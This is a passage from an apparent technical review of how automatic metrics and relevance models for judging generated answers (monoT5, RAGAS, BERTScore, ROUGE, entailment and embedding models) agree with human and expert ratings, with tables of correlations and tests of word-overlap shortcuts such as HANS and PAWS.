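Eight language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), wrote 16,000 answers. Larger models generally scored higher, and detailed prompts helped, but the scores bunched together at the top. ChatGPT averaged 0.998. With the most detailed prompt, Llama-2 7B averaged 0.995 and Falcon 7B 0.988. With 134 pages per question, an average of about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6 pages ranked above these models' answers, respectively. A perfect model would score only 0.002 higher than ChatGPT, so NRP on these pages can't distinguish between today's much stronger models.

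### Agreement with a physician

To check monoT5 against human judgement, Heineking and colleagues took 20 of the questions and had a physician rank five texts for each. Four were answers from ChatGPT, Llama-2 13B, GPT-2 XL and the smallest GPT-2, and the fifth was the web page that monoT5 ranked highest. The average Kendall correlation between the physician's rankings and monoT5's was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78), which means they ordered about eight in ten pairs of texts the same way. The correlation for individual questions ranged from −0.2 to 1.

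In an earlier version of the paper, Heineking and colleagues also reported a rank-biased overlap of 0.84. With the setting they used, this measure averages the share of texts that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on down to the top five. There are only five texts, so the top five always match completely. The score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because a random order would average 0.60.

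The earlier version also reports how often each text received each rank. The average ranks below are calculated from those counts, with 1 as the best.

| Text | monoT5 | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.70 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.25 | 3.60 |
| Web page | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| GPT-2 | 4.90 | 4.80 |

On average, monoT5 ranked the four language models in the same order as the physician did, but its rankings for individual questions were less useful. The counts show that using the same ranking for every question, regardless of the answers, would have given a higher average Kendall correlation with the physician (0.83, compared with monoT5's 0.64). That fixed ranking puts ChatGPT first, followed by Llama-2, the web page, GPT-2 XL and GPT-2.

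The rule benefits somewhat from hindsight, because nobody could be sure in advance where to rank the web page. But moving the page to fourth place still gives 0.79, and moving it to last gives 0.63. Knowing which model wrote each answer was therefore about as informative as the answer's monoT5 score, or more so.

The choice of models explains much of this. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and often becomes incoherent within a paragraph, so telling its answers from ChatGPT's takes no medical knowledge. The closest comparison was between ChatGPT and Llama-2, where monoT5 ranked Llama-2's answer higher on seven questions while the physician preferred it on one.

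The study also used only one physician, a co-author, so it doesn't measure how closely two physicians would agree. MonoT5 had picked the best of ten answers from each model, so the physician never saw the ones it ranked low. The result supports using a relevance model to tell weak language models from strong ones, but it provides little evidence that a relevance model can choose between two competent medical answers, and no evidence that it can spot a dangerous error in a fluent one.

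### Relevance models on ordinary passages

monoT5's judgements seem to be rough even on web passages, the kind of text it was trained for. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared relevance models with professional assessors on five years of search competitions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three sizes of monoT5 had kappas between 0.24 and 0.43, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for an LLM judge based on GPT-4o. Rank1, a family of relevance models that write out their reasoning first, came close to GPT-4o, but the smallest Rank1 model has seven billion parameters.

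System-level agreement was again much higher. On one standard measure, rankings of search systems based on monoT5's labels had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 to 0.91 with rankings based on the assessors' labels. However, each relevance model scored search results highest when it or a closely related model had ranked them. A developer who evaluates a search system with the same model that ranks its results is therefore likely to get an inflated score.

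Another bias could affect NRP because it ranks generated text among human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites earlier findings that neural search models often rank passages written by language models above human-written ones with similar meaning, and links this preference to training on relevance labels such as those in MS MARCO. Heineking and colleagues saw no consistent bias in monoT5. However, monoT5 ranked GPT-2 XL above the web page on average, whereas the physician did the reverse, a difference consistent with such a bias.

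### Working backwards from the answer

A widely used score for relevance starts from the answer and tries to recover the question. It is part of RAGAS, a toolkit that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The score, called answer relevance, combines a language model with a bi-encoder. The language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The bi-encoder then turns these questions and the real one into vectors. With q for the real question and qᵢ for the generated ones:

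AR = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

Suppose the question is "Is the drug safe in pregnancy?" and the answer is "The drug is safe in pregnancy". The language model might write three questions whose cosines with the real one are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, for an average score of 0.95. The opposite answer, "The drug is not safe in pregnancy", leads to the same questions and gets about the same score. A correct one-word answer, "No", could score far lower than either, because the language model can infer almost nothing about the question from it.

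Es and colleagues acknowledge that the score "does not take into account factuality". They designed it to penalise incomplete answers and redundant information. To test it, they had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent Wikipedia articles twice, once normally and once in a deliberately incomplete way. The score favoured the same answer as human annotators 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT was asked to rate each answer's relevance out of ten. None of the answers was deliberately false, so the test doesn't cover factual errors, which matter most in medical advice.

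RAGAS has a separate faithfulness score, which uses a language model to check what share of the answer's claims the retrieved documents support. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) combines relevance and faithfulness into a single quality score, so that a confident answer with no support loses credit even if it is highly relevant.

### Preferences between answers from RAG systems

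In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared RAGAS scores with older metrics on the same answers. They used 280 pairs of answers by eight RAG systems to questions in ten domains, from finance to novels. Two annotators said which answer in each pair was better, and by how much, for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these preferences and the difference between the two answers' scores on each metric.

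| Score | Compared with | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | Retrieved documents | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | Question | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| RAGAS answer correctness | Reference | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
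| RAGAS answer similarity | Reference | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| RAGChecker | Reference | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| One annotator against the other | – | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Answer relevance barely correlated with people's preferences. With 280 pairs, the sampling error is about ±0.12, so the true correlation with overall quality could be zero. The annotators weren't asked about relevance, and most of the answers were probably on topic, so there was little difference in relevance to measure. The score may still detect off-topic answers, but it is little better than guessing at choosing the better of two relevant ones.

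Answer similarity did much better, although it is only the cosine between OpenAI embeddings of the answer and the reference. It came close to RAGChecker, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to split both texts into claims and check each claim against the other text. Answer similarity had a lower correlation for correctness than for completeness, as one would expect from a score that rewards having the same content as the reference. ROUGE-L beat BERTScore on all three qualities, so learned representations do not always outperform counting words.

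The study's design probably favoured the scores that use a reference. While rating, the annotators could read GPT-4's critiques, which compared each answer with the reference. This would pull their ratings towards the reference and towards each other, so the figures in the last row may be higher than two people would reach unaided. GPT-4 also wrote the long reference answers for most of the domains, by expanding short human ones, and it generated the answers in two of the eight systems. If those answers resembled its references in style, their similarity scores would be higher.

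### Similarity to one good answer

Embedding similarity had looked even better in an earlier study that compared whole models. In *SemScore*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) used 252 instructions, such as requests for blog ideas or code, each with a response by a human expert. SemScore is the cosine between a bi-encoder's vectors for a model's response and the expert's. They averaged it for each of 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, and compared these averages with average human ratings.

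| Metric | Kendall | Pearson | Pairs of models in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 | 62 of 66 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 61 of 66 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 | 59 of 66 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.485 | 49 of 66 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall figures. SemScore's lead over BERTScore comes from a single pair of models, and its lead over ROUGE-L comes from three pairs. One expert did most of the new ratings. The models differed enormously in quality, and two had not been trained to follow instructions. These figures are system-level, so they don't show whether SemScore can pick the better of two responses to the same instruction.

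Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, did test single texts, but their human labels covered web passages, not generated answers. For each search query, they took two passages that assessors had graded differently and a third from the top grade as an example. The embedding method selected whichever passage had the higher cosine similarity to the example. It agreed with the assessors more often than GPT-4 did when labelling each passage separately, partly because GPT-4 often gave both passages the same label, while the cosine similarities never tied. GPT-4 did better than the embeddings when it compared the two passages directly.

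Arabzadeh and Clarke then applied the method to answers from four language models, both when the models answered normally and when they were told to lie. Each model's normal answers were more similar on average to the top-graded passages than its lies were. This is encouraging, but many individual lies could still score higher than true answers. They had no human labels for the generated answers, and they explicitly left factual correctness to a separate check.

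### When questions become more open

The kind of question can matter more than the choice of metric. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 long answers by seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The questions came from WikiEval, a set of factual questions created by Es and colleagues; ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with several valid answers; and ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers.

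The first three columns of figures are the overall Spearman correlations that Xian and colleagues report. The last column is the simple mean of their seven ANTIQUE correlations, one for each answering model.

| Judge | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE | ANTIQUE, mean within models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | – | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
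| GPT-4 with detailed criteria | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Both reference-based metrics slightly outperformed GPT-4 on the factual questions but were useless on the open-ended ones. The paper labels its overall ANTIQUE figures as averages, but they differ too much from the means in the last column, so they probably come from pooling all the answers. If so, BERTScore's scores were close to random among answers by the same model and tended to be higher for models that people rated lower.

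Length is a likely cause, since ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers grew longer. On ANTIQUE, the LLM judges' scores instead rose with length more than human scores did. Answer relevance doesn't use a reference, which avoids one problem with open-ended questions, but its correlations were still far below GPT-4's.

Little of this evidence concerns current models. No published study appears to have repeated the physician test with answers from 2025 or 2026 models, or to have compared small relevance models' scores with human ratings of such answers. Developers still use the older scores. For example, *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, includes answer relevance among its four main measures.

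New tests will also need more than one expert. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had specialists, most of them with doctorates, compare long research reports by AI systems, and their agreement with each other was only 55.0%. When agreement is that low, how well an automatic judge matches a single specialist depends heavily on which specialist the researchers hire.

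## How far the model scores agree with reference-based metrics

For single answers, published correlations between encoder judges and reference-based metrics range from about 0 to 0.75. The highest come from pairs in which both scores use the reference answer. Correlations are often higher, sometimes above 0.9, when researchers rank whole systems by their average scores. But agreement between two metrics is poor evidence that either is right, and a metric can still be useful if it disagrees with another.

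### What agreement with people implies

On SQuAD answer pairs that shared words, Risch and colleagues found a correlation with human labels of 0.75 for SAS, their cross-encoder trained on similarity, and 0.60 for token F1. Even with correlations this high, SAS and token F1 could be uncorrelated with each other.

The reason is geometric. Subtract the average from each set of scores and treat the result as a vector with one coordinate per answer. The Pearson correlation between two sets of scores is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.75 with people corresponds to an angle of 41.4°, and 0.60 to an angle of 53.1°. If the two metrics lie on the same side of the human vector, they can be as close as 11.7° to each other. If they lie on opposite sides, they can be 94.5° apart. With a and b for the metrics' correlations with people and r for their correlation with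 each other, taking cosines gives:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The correlation (r) between SAS and token F1 could be anything from −0.08 to 0.98. The same limits apply to Spearman correlations, as long as all three figures come from the same answers.

The correlation r between two metrics is tightly limited only when both correlate very strongly with human judgments. If each has a correlation of a with human judgments, r can be as low as 2a² − 1. This minimum is −0.02 when a is 0.7, 0.28 when a is 0.8, and 0.62 when a is 0.9. Few metrics in this field reach 0.9 on single answers.

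The formula also works in the other direction, which matters to developers who test a new metric against an established one instead of against human judgments. If the established metric correlates with human judgments at 0.60 and the new metric correlates with the established one at 0.80, the new metric's correlation with human judgments could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

If two metrics had nothing in common beyond their link to the human ratings, r would equal ab, which is 0.45 for SAS and token F1. Any agreement above ab comes from something the ratings don't reflect, which may be a shared error, such as a preference for long answers, or real quality that noisy ratings missed.

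### Agreement on single answers

Few studies publish correlations between metrics, and fewer include a cross-encoder. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, by Oro, Granata and colleagues, does both. GPT-4 Turbo answered 50 questions about books and 50 about film scripts, and three annotators agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. The metrics included BEM, the BERT model trained on answer equivalence, and two RAGAS scores, answer correctness and answer relevance. Answer correctness uses a language model to split the candidate and the reference into claims, then computes an F1 score from the claims they share. Answer relevance ignores the reference. The table gives Spearman correlations. The RAGAS scores use GPT-3.5 except where noted.

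| Pair | Books | Film scripts |
|---|---|---|
| BEM and answer correctness | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| BEM and answer relevance | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Answer relevance run on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| BEM and people | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Answer correctness and people | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Answer relevance and people | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Answer relevance on GPT-4 and people | 0.15 | 0.41 |

A small encoder and a much larger language model agree well when both compare the answer with the reference. BEM agrees much less with answer relevance. Their correlation is 0.22, which is compatible with zero given only 50 questions.

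The two versions of answer relevance clearly share errors. If their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other on the book questions would be about 0.04, the product of their correlations with human judgments, but it is 0.63. They use the same method with different language models, so their agreement shows that the method is fairly repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate.

Agreement between BEM and answer correctness also depends on the material. On 50 Italian questions about asset management, the agreement fell to 0.28, and BEM's correlation with human judgments fell to 0.21. BEM was trained on English answers, which probably explains part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Answer correctness run on GPT-3.5 also correlated less with human judgments, at 0.05.

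Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, compared word overlap with a bi-encoder. Nine language models played the controller for a flight over San Francisco Bay, and the researchers compared each reply with the real controller's. An expert rated 180 of the replies, and GPT-5.5 served as an LLM judge. BLEU-1 is BLEU restricted to single words. The figures are Spearman correlations on the 180 expert-rated replies.

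| | BLEU-1 | Bi-encoder | LLM judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| BLEU-1 | – | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.30 | – | 0.10 | 0.09 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 correlate more strongly with each other (0.58) than either does with the expert's ratings, and only ROUGE-L correlates with those ratings at all. Anyone who validated BLEU-1 against ROUGE-L would therefore have adopted a metric that does not measure quality here. The bi-encoder does little better than BLEU-1. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that its scores carry little information because all air traffic control messages are close in meaning.

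Even ROUGE-L is a rough guide to the quality of a single reply. Two replies scored 0.39, but the expert rated one 5 out of 5 and the other, which told an aircraft in the air to taxi, 2 out of 5.

The expert could see the LLM judge's scores while rating, which probably raised the agreement between the expert and the judge. The researchers also sent the judge only the 25 replies from each experimental condition that were most similar to the real controller's. This narrowed the range of similarity scores and may have lowered the metrics' correlations with both the judge and the expert.

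Averaging raised ROUGE-L's correlation with the expert across the nine models to 0.81, but BLEU-1's stayed at −0.03.

### Agreement on the ranking of systems

The largest set of scores comes from *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law. It had 12 language models write full solutions to 581 published exam cases and short, reasoned answers to 531 yes-or-no questions. It scored the output with several reference-based metrics and with GPT-5.4-mini as an LLM judge. The Spearman correlations below use each model's average scores.

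| Pair | Exam cases | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE and BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE and LLM judge | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| BERTScore and LLM judge | 0.97 | −0.03 |

ROUGE and BERTScore agree with each other almost equally well on both tasks (first row). On the exam cases, both produce nearly the same ranking as the judge, but on the short questions neither ranking has any relation to the judge's. Agreement between the two metrics therefore doesn't show whether either agrees with the judge.

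On the short questions, both metrics ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 last, but the judge ranked it third, and it also came third in the share of correct yes-or-no decisions. Its answers were the longest, at 167 words on average, and the extra words probably lowered its scores on both metrics.

On the exam cases, BLEU ranks the 12 models almost exactly by the average length of their solutions, with a correlation of 0.99. BLEU's brevity penalty probably explains this, since the experts' solutions were likely longer than most of the models'. METEOR, a lexical metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, ranks the models in the same order as BLEU apart from one tie. Because both metrics mostly measure length here, their agreement is little evidence that the ranking reflects quality.

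BLEU's ranking still correlated with the judge's at 0.75, because the judge also tended to score longer solutions higher. The ranking by cosine similarity of sentence embeddings had the same correlation with the judge's. Yet the BLEU and embedding rankings correlated with each other at only 0.25, close to the lowest value possible given their correlations with the judge (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the shortest solutions and came joint last on BLEU but joint fourth on embedding similarity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest and came first on BLEU but ninth on embedding similarity.

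Disagreement of this kind can be useful. If two metrics are put on the same scale and averaged, the average correlates with people, or with any other standard, at:

(a + b) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

The lower r is, the better the combination. With a and b at 0.75 and r at 0.25, the result is 0.95, which matches the actual correlation between the averaged BLEU and similarity ranks and the judge's ranking. With r at 0.95, averaging would have raised the correlation from 0.75 to only 0.76. This pair was picked with hindsight from 12 models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other data. But the principle may help explain why combining three different methods improved results on TRUE.

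### Where counting words does well

The rankings above rely on an LLM judge. To compare the metrics with people, Nagl and colleagues used a pool of five graders. Three of the five independently marked each of 45 exam solutions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. BLEU correlated with the average grade at 0.70 and ROUGE at 0.68. BERTScore's figure was 0.59, but it covers only the 15 solutions that models wrote without human help. All the metrics have scores for those 15:

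| Metric | Pearson correlation with graders, 15 solutions |
|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | −0.01 |

MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares token vectors, but it measures how far one text's vectors would have to move to match the other's. MoverScore ranked first, so the results don't show that lexical metrics beat learned representations in general. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore runs from about 0.11 to 0.85, which includes the figures for all the lexical metrics.

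The lexical metrics did well partly because German law students learn to write solutions in a fixed four-step form and to cite statutes precisely, so a good solution shares many phrases with the reference. The graders also marked against the same reference solutions, which favours any metric that uses them. Length contributed too, since controlling for it weakened the lexical correlations but did not remove them.

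On biomedical questions, word overlap agreed with expert ratings almost as well as a specialised encoder did. *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* (Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic metrics with expert ratings from BioASQ, an international question-answering competition, in batches of about 100 answers. On a combined score for precision and recall, the average Spearman correlation was 0.36 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and 0.39 for BERTScore run on an encoder trained on scientific papers. GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt also reached 0.39, and fine-tuning it on earlier ratings raised this to 0.51.

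ROUGE-2 and BERTScore may not have given high marks to the same answers. With correlations this low, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.71 to almost 1, and Hijazi and colleagues don't report it.

### What raises or lowers agreement

When good answers have to use certain phrases, as in German legal exams, counting the words an answer shares with the reference becomes a reasonable measure of content. But fixed wording also gives all answers similar bi-encoder embeddings, as it did in air traffic control, which makes good and bad answers harder to separate by embedding similarity.

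Answer length can make two metrics agree with each other but disagree with people. Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, had four models answer 50 Portuguese questions about oceans and climate in at most one short sentence. ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked the models identically, with GPT-4o first and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, last. Human ratings of completeness put Sabiá-3 first and GPT-4o last, and reversed the metrics' order for five of the six pairs of models. Sabiá-3 tended to write more than the prompt allowed, and people liked the extra detail that the metrics penalised. Which ranking is right depends on whether following the length instruction matters.

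Short answers are also hard to score by overlap when one word decides whether they are right. In the German yes-or-no questions, 40 of the 100 points depended on the decision, but changing "yes" to "no" hardly changes the overlap with a reference of several dozen words. On single answers, ROUGE's correlation with the LLM judge was 0.52 for the exam cases and 0.25 for the yes-or-no questions, while BERTScore's was 0.37 and 0.26.

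The spread of quality among the answers can matter more than the choice of metric. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, studied whether simplified French insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Five law students rated simplifications by GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers compared each metric's scores with the average ratings for about 90 of these simplifications. They then added easy pairs to the test, some of identical sentences and some of unrelated ones, which together outnumbered the real simplifications two to one.

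| Metric | Real simplifications only | With easy pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| QuestEval (generates and answers questions) | −0.05 | 0.68 |

Both tests used the same metrics and the same real simplifications. The correlations rose because almost any metric scores identical sentences above unrelated ones, and agreement between metrics has to rise for the same reason. On the real simplifications, the formula allows a correlation between BERTScore and the bi-encoder anywhere from −0.82 to 0.94, but with the easy pairs added, it must be at least 0.73. A benchmark that mixes very good and very bad answers therefore makes metrics look interchangeable even if they disagree on every close case.

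One problem with the first column is that the law students' ratings agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10). The metrics were also mostly built for English, so using them on French may explain part of their weakness. Beauchemin and colleagues trained a French encoder on the students' ratings, and it reached 0.74 on the real simplifications.

A narrow spread of human scores, by contrast, lowers correlations. In the Portuguese study, the models' average human scores for correctness were all between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5, which left little variation for a metric to detect. The annotators also agreed only slightly to moderately with one another. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both had correlations with correctness of 0.04 or less on single answers, but even a good metric would have had a low correlation under these conditions, so the result is weaker evidence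 against the metrics than it appears.

When there are very few systems to rank, metrics can also easily agree by chance. *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, by Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, compared two systems on 50 questions from a consulting company. BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore all gave the higher score to the system that used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the company's experts also preferred. But a metric unrelated to quality would rank the experts' choice first half the time, and metrics that count many of the same words are likely to agree with each other.

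Miyaji and colleagues conclude that BERTScore reflects meaning better than the lexical metrics do because its values were higher, about 0.70 compared with about 0.09 for BLEU. The two metrics use different scales, so the higher values don't show that BERTScore is more accurate. Junqueira and Moreira make a similar mistake when they criticise BERTScore for giving 0.59 to a wrong answer. The four models' average BERTScores were between 0.78 and 0.81, so 0.59 was well below the score of a typical answer. Their LLM judge gave the same wrong answer full marks.

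## Controlled tests of shared wording

Right answers usually share more words with the reference than wrong ones do, so a judge that mostly matched words could still agree fairly well with people. Correlation with human ratings therefore can't show whether a judge relies on shared words. Controlled tests can, because they change the meaning while keeping the words almost the same. If the score stays high, it depends on the words.

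### Entailment models

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built to check whether entailment models had learned three shortcuts. Each shortcut in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
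| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

MultiNLI, the standard training set, does little to discourage these shortcuts. It has 2,158 training pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation and still keep the overlap shortcut.

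HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was 84% accurate on MultiNLI's own test set. All four labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. BERT mislabelled every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the models' shortcuts.

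When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, partly because it learned the templates. In one experiment, they left passive sentences that entail their hypothesis out of the training data but kept those that don't. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that entails its hypothesis.

Work from the same period also found that the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. For example, "not" is common in hypotheses labelled as contradictions in standard training sets. *WANLI* (2022) reports that a simple word-based classifier that saw only the hypotheses was 49.6% accurate on MultiNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. The effect on a grader depends on which text is the hypothesis. When a document is the premise and the candidate is the hypothesis, the candidate's wording may change the score regardless of the document's content.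 When the reference is the hypothesis, it is the same for every candidate, so this flaw matters less for ranking them.

Newer models do better on HANS, though the gain depends on the network and the training data. The table combines results from *WANLI* and from *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches for a classifier's shortcuts so that developers can retrain it to rely on them less. RoBERTa-large is a larger successor to BERT. Random guessing scores 50% on HANS.

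| Network | Training data | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MultiNLI | 52.4% |
| BERT-base, retrained with UNMASK | MultiNLI | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI and FEVER | 76.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 78.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI and WANLI | 82.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | WANLI | 89.3% |

With the same training data, RoBERTa-large scores 26 points higher than BERT-base. Adding more of the usual datasets makes almost no difference, even though one of them, ANLI, consists of pairs that people wrote to fool models. WANLI makes a large difference with about a quarter as many examples as MultiNLI. GPT-3 generated WANLI's pairs from MultiNLI examples that were ambiguous to a classifier, and people then labelled the new pairs and revised some of them. The word-based classifier, given only the hypothesis, was also less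 accurate on WANLI, at 41.6%.

Because half of the HANS pairs are entailed, these figures put an upper bound on the share of non-entailed pairs each model wrongly accepts. That bound is 44% for the RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and 21% for the one trained on WANLI. These results are far better than those from 2019, but the errors would still be noticeable in grading. BERT-base is still about as weak as before, correctly rejecting only 9.5% of the non-entailed pairs that test the overlap shortcut. *UNMASK* raised this to 54.3%, plus or minus 19 points across three training runs.

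Word overlap can still help predict the label in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests entailment about Southeast Asian culture, tried a rule that predicts entailment when word overlap is high, contradiction when it is middling and neutral when it is low. The rule had an F1 of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard set that remained.

Shared wording can mislead large language models too. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and other entailment sets. The models did poorly without worked examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better still. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results are little evidence of how current LLM judges behave.

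### The same words in a different order

The equivalent of HANS for similarity models is *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a set of 108,463 sentence pairs built from Quora questions and Wikipedia. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. To make such pairs, a program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and kept the result only if a language model scored it as plausible. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair.

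A BERT model trained on ordinary Quora question pairs was more than 90% accurate on similar pairs but 33% accurate on the Quora part of PAWS. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on PAWS to 85% without lowering it on ordinary question pairs. A model that ignores word order could not learn the task even when trained on PAWS examples.

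In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) ran a stricter test on current encoders. Deng chose 900 English pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, so that the sentences in paraphrase pairs shared as many words as those in non-paraphrase pairs. Performance is measured by ROC AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typical BGE, E5 and GTE models | Bi-encoder | 0.55–0.65 |
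| Best of 19 embedding models | Bi-encoder | 0.70 |
| Two MiniLM models trained on MS MARCO | Cross-encoder for relevance | 0.55–0.56 |
| Jina reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder for relevance | 0.64 |
| Three BGE rerankers | Cross-encoder for relevance | 0.89–0.94 |

The MiniLM models read both sentences together and are still close to guessing, so joint reading is not enough. Deng attributes their poor results to scoring relevance rather than sameness of meaning. Their small size doesn't explain the results, because a MiniLM cross-encoder trained on the full PAWS training set reached 0.91. Deng did not test a cross-encoder trained on similarity ratings, such as SAS.

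Training can also teach bi-encoders the distinction, but it makes them worse at measuring ordinary similarity. After training on PAWS, three of them reached 0.87 to 0.93, but their correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6.

Entailment models do well on these pairs. On the PAWS part of its test set, *TRUE* reports an AUC of 0.87 for an entailment model with 11 billion parameters and 0.90 for SummaC, compared with 0.76 for BERTScore and 0.67 for BLEURT. Token F1 classified 50.2% of the development pairs correctly. These pairs were not matched for overlap, so the figures aren't comparable with Deng's.

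*Sentence Smith* (2025) appears to contradict Deng, but it used an easier test. It gave embedding models a sentence from PAWS, its paraphrase and an edited version with a different meaning. Many models, including some from the same BGE, E5 and GTE families, rated the paraphrase closer to the original more than 90% of the time. However, each model only had to compare two versions of one sentence, and the PAWS paraphrases stay close to the original in structure, which made some edited versions easy to reject. On a second set with more varied paraphrases, the same three families scored about 0.69.

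### How one relevance model computes its score

These tests show what a judge gets wrong but not how it computes a score. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced that computation in ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a small relevance model of the kind that scored near chance in Deng's test.

BM25 is the classic formula for ranking search results by shared words. Each word t of the query adds to a passage's score:

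score = Σₜ IDF(t) · f·(k + 1) ÷ (f + k·(1 − b + b·L/M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average passage length. IDF (inverse document frequency) is larger for words that occur in few passages, so "ibuprofen" counts for more than "take". The constant b sets the penalty for long passages, and k controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a passage of average length adds the word's IDF to the score, two occurrences add 1.38 times the IDF and ten add 1.96 times. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives the two flight sentences the same score.

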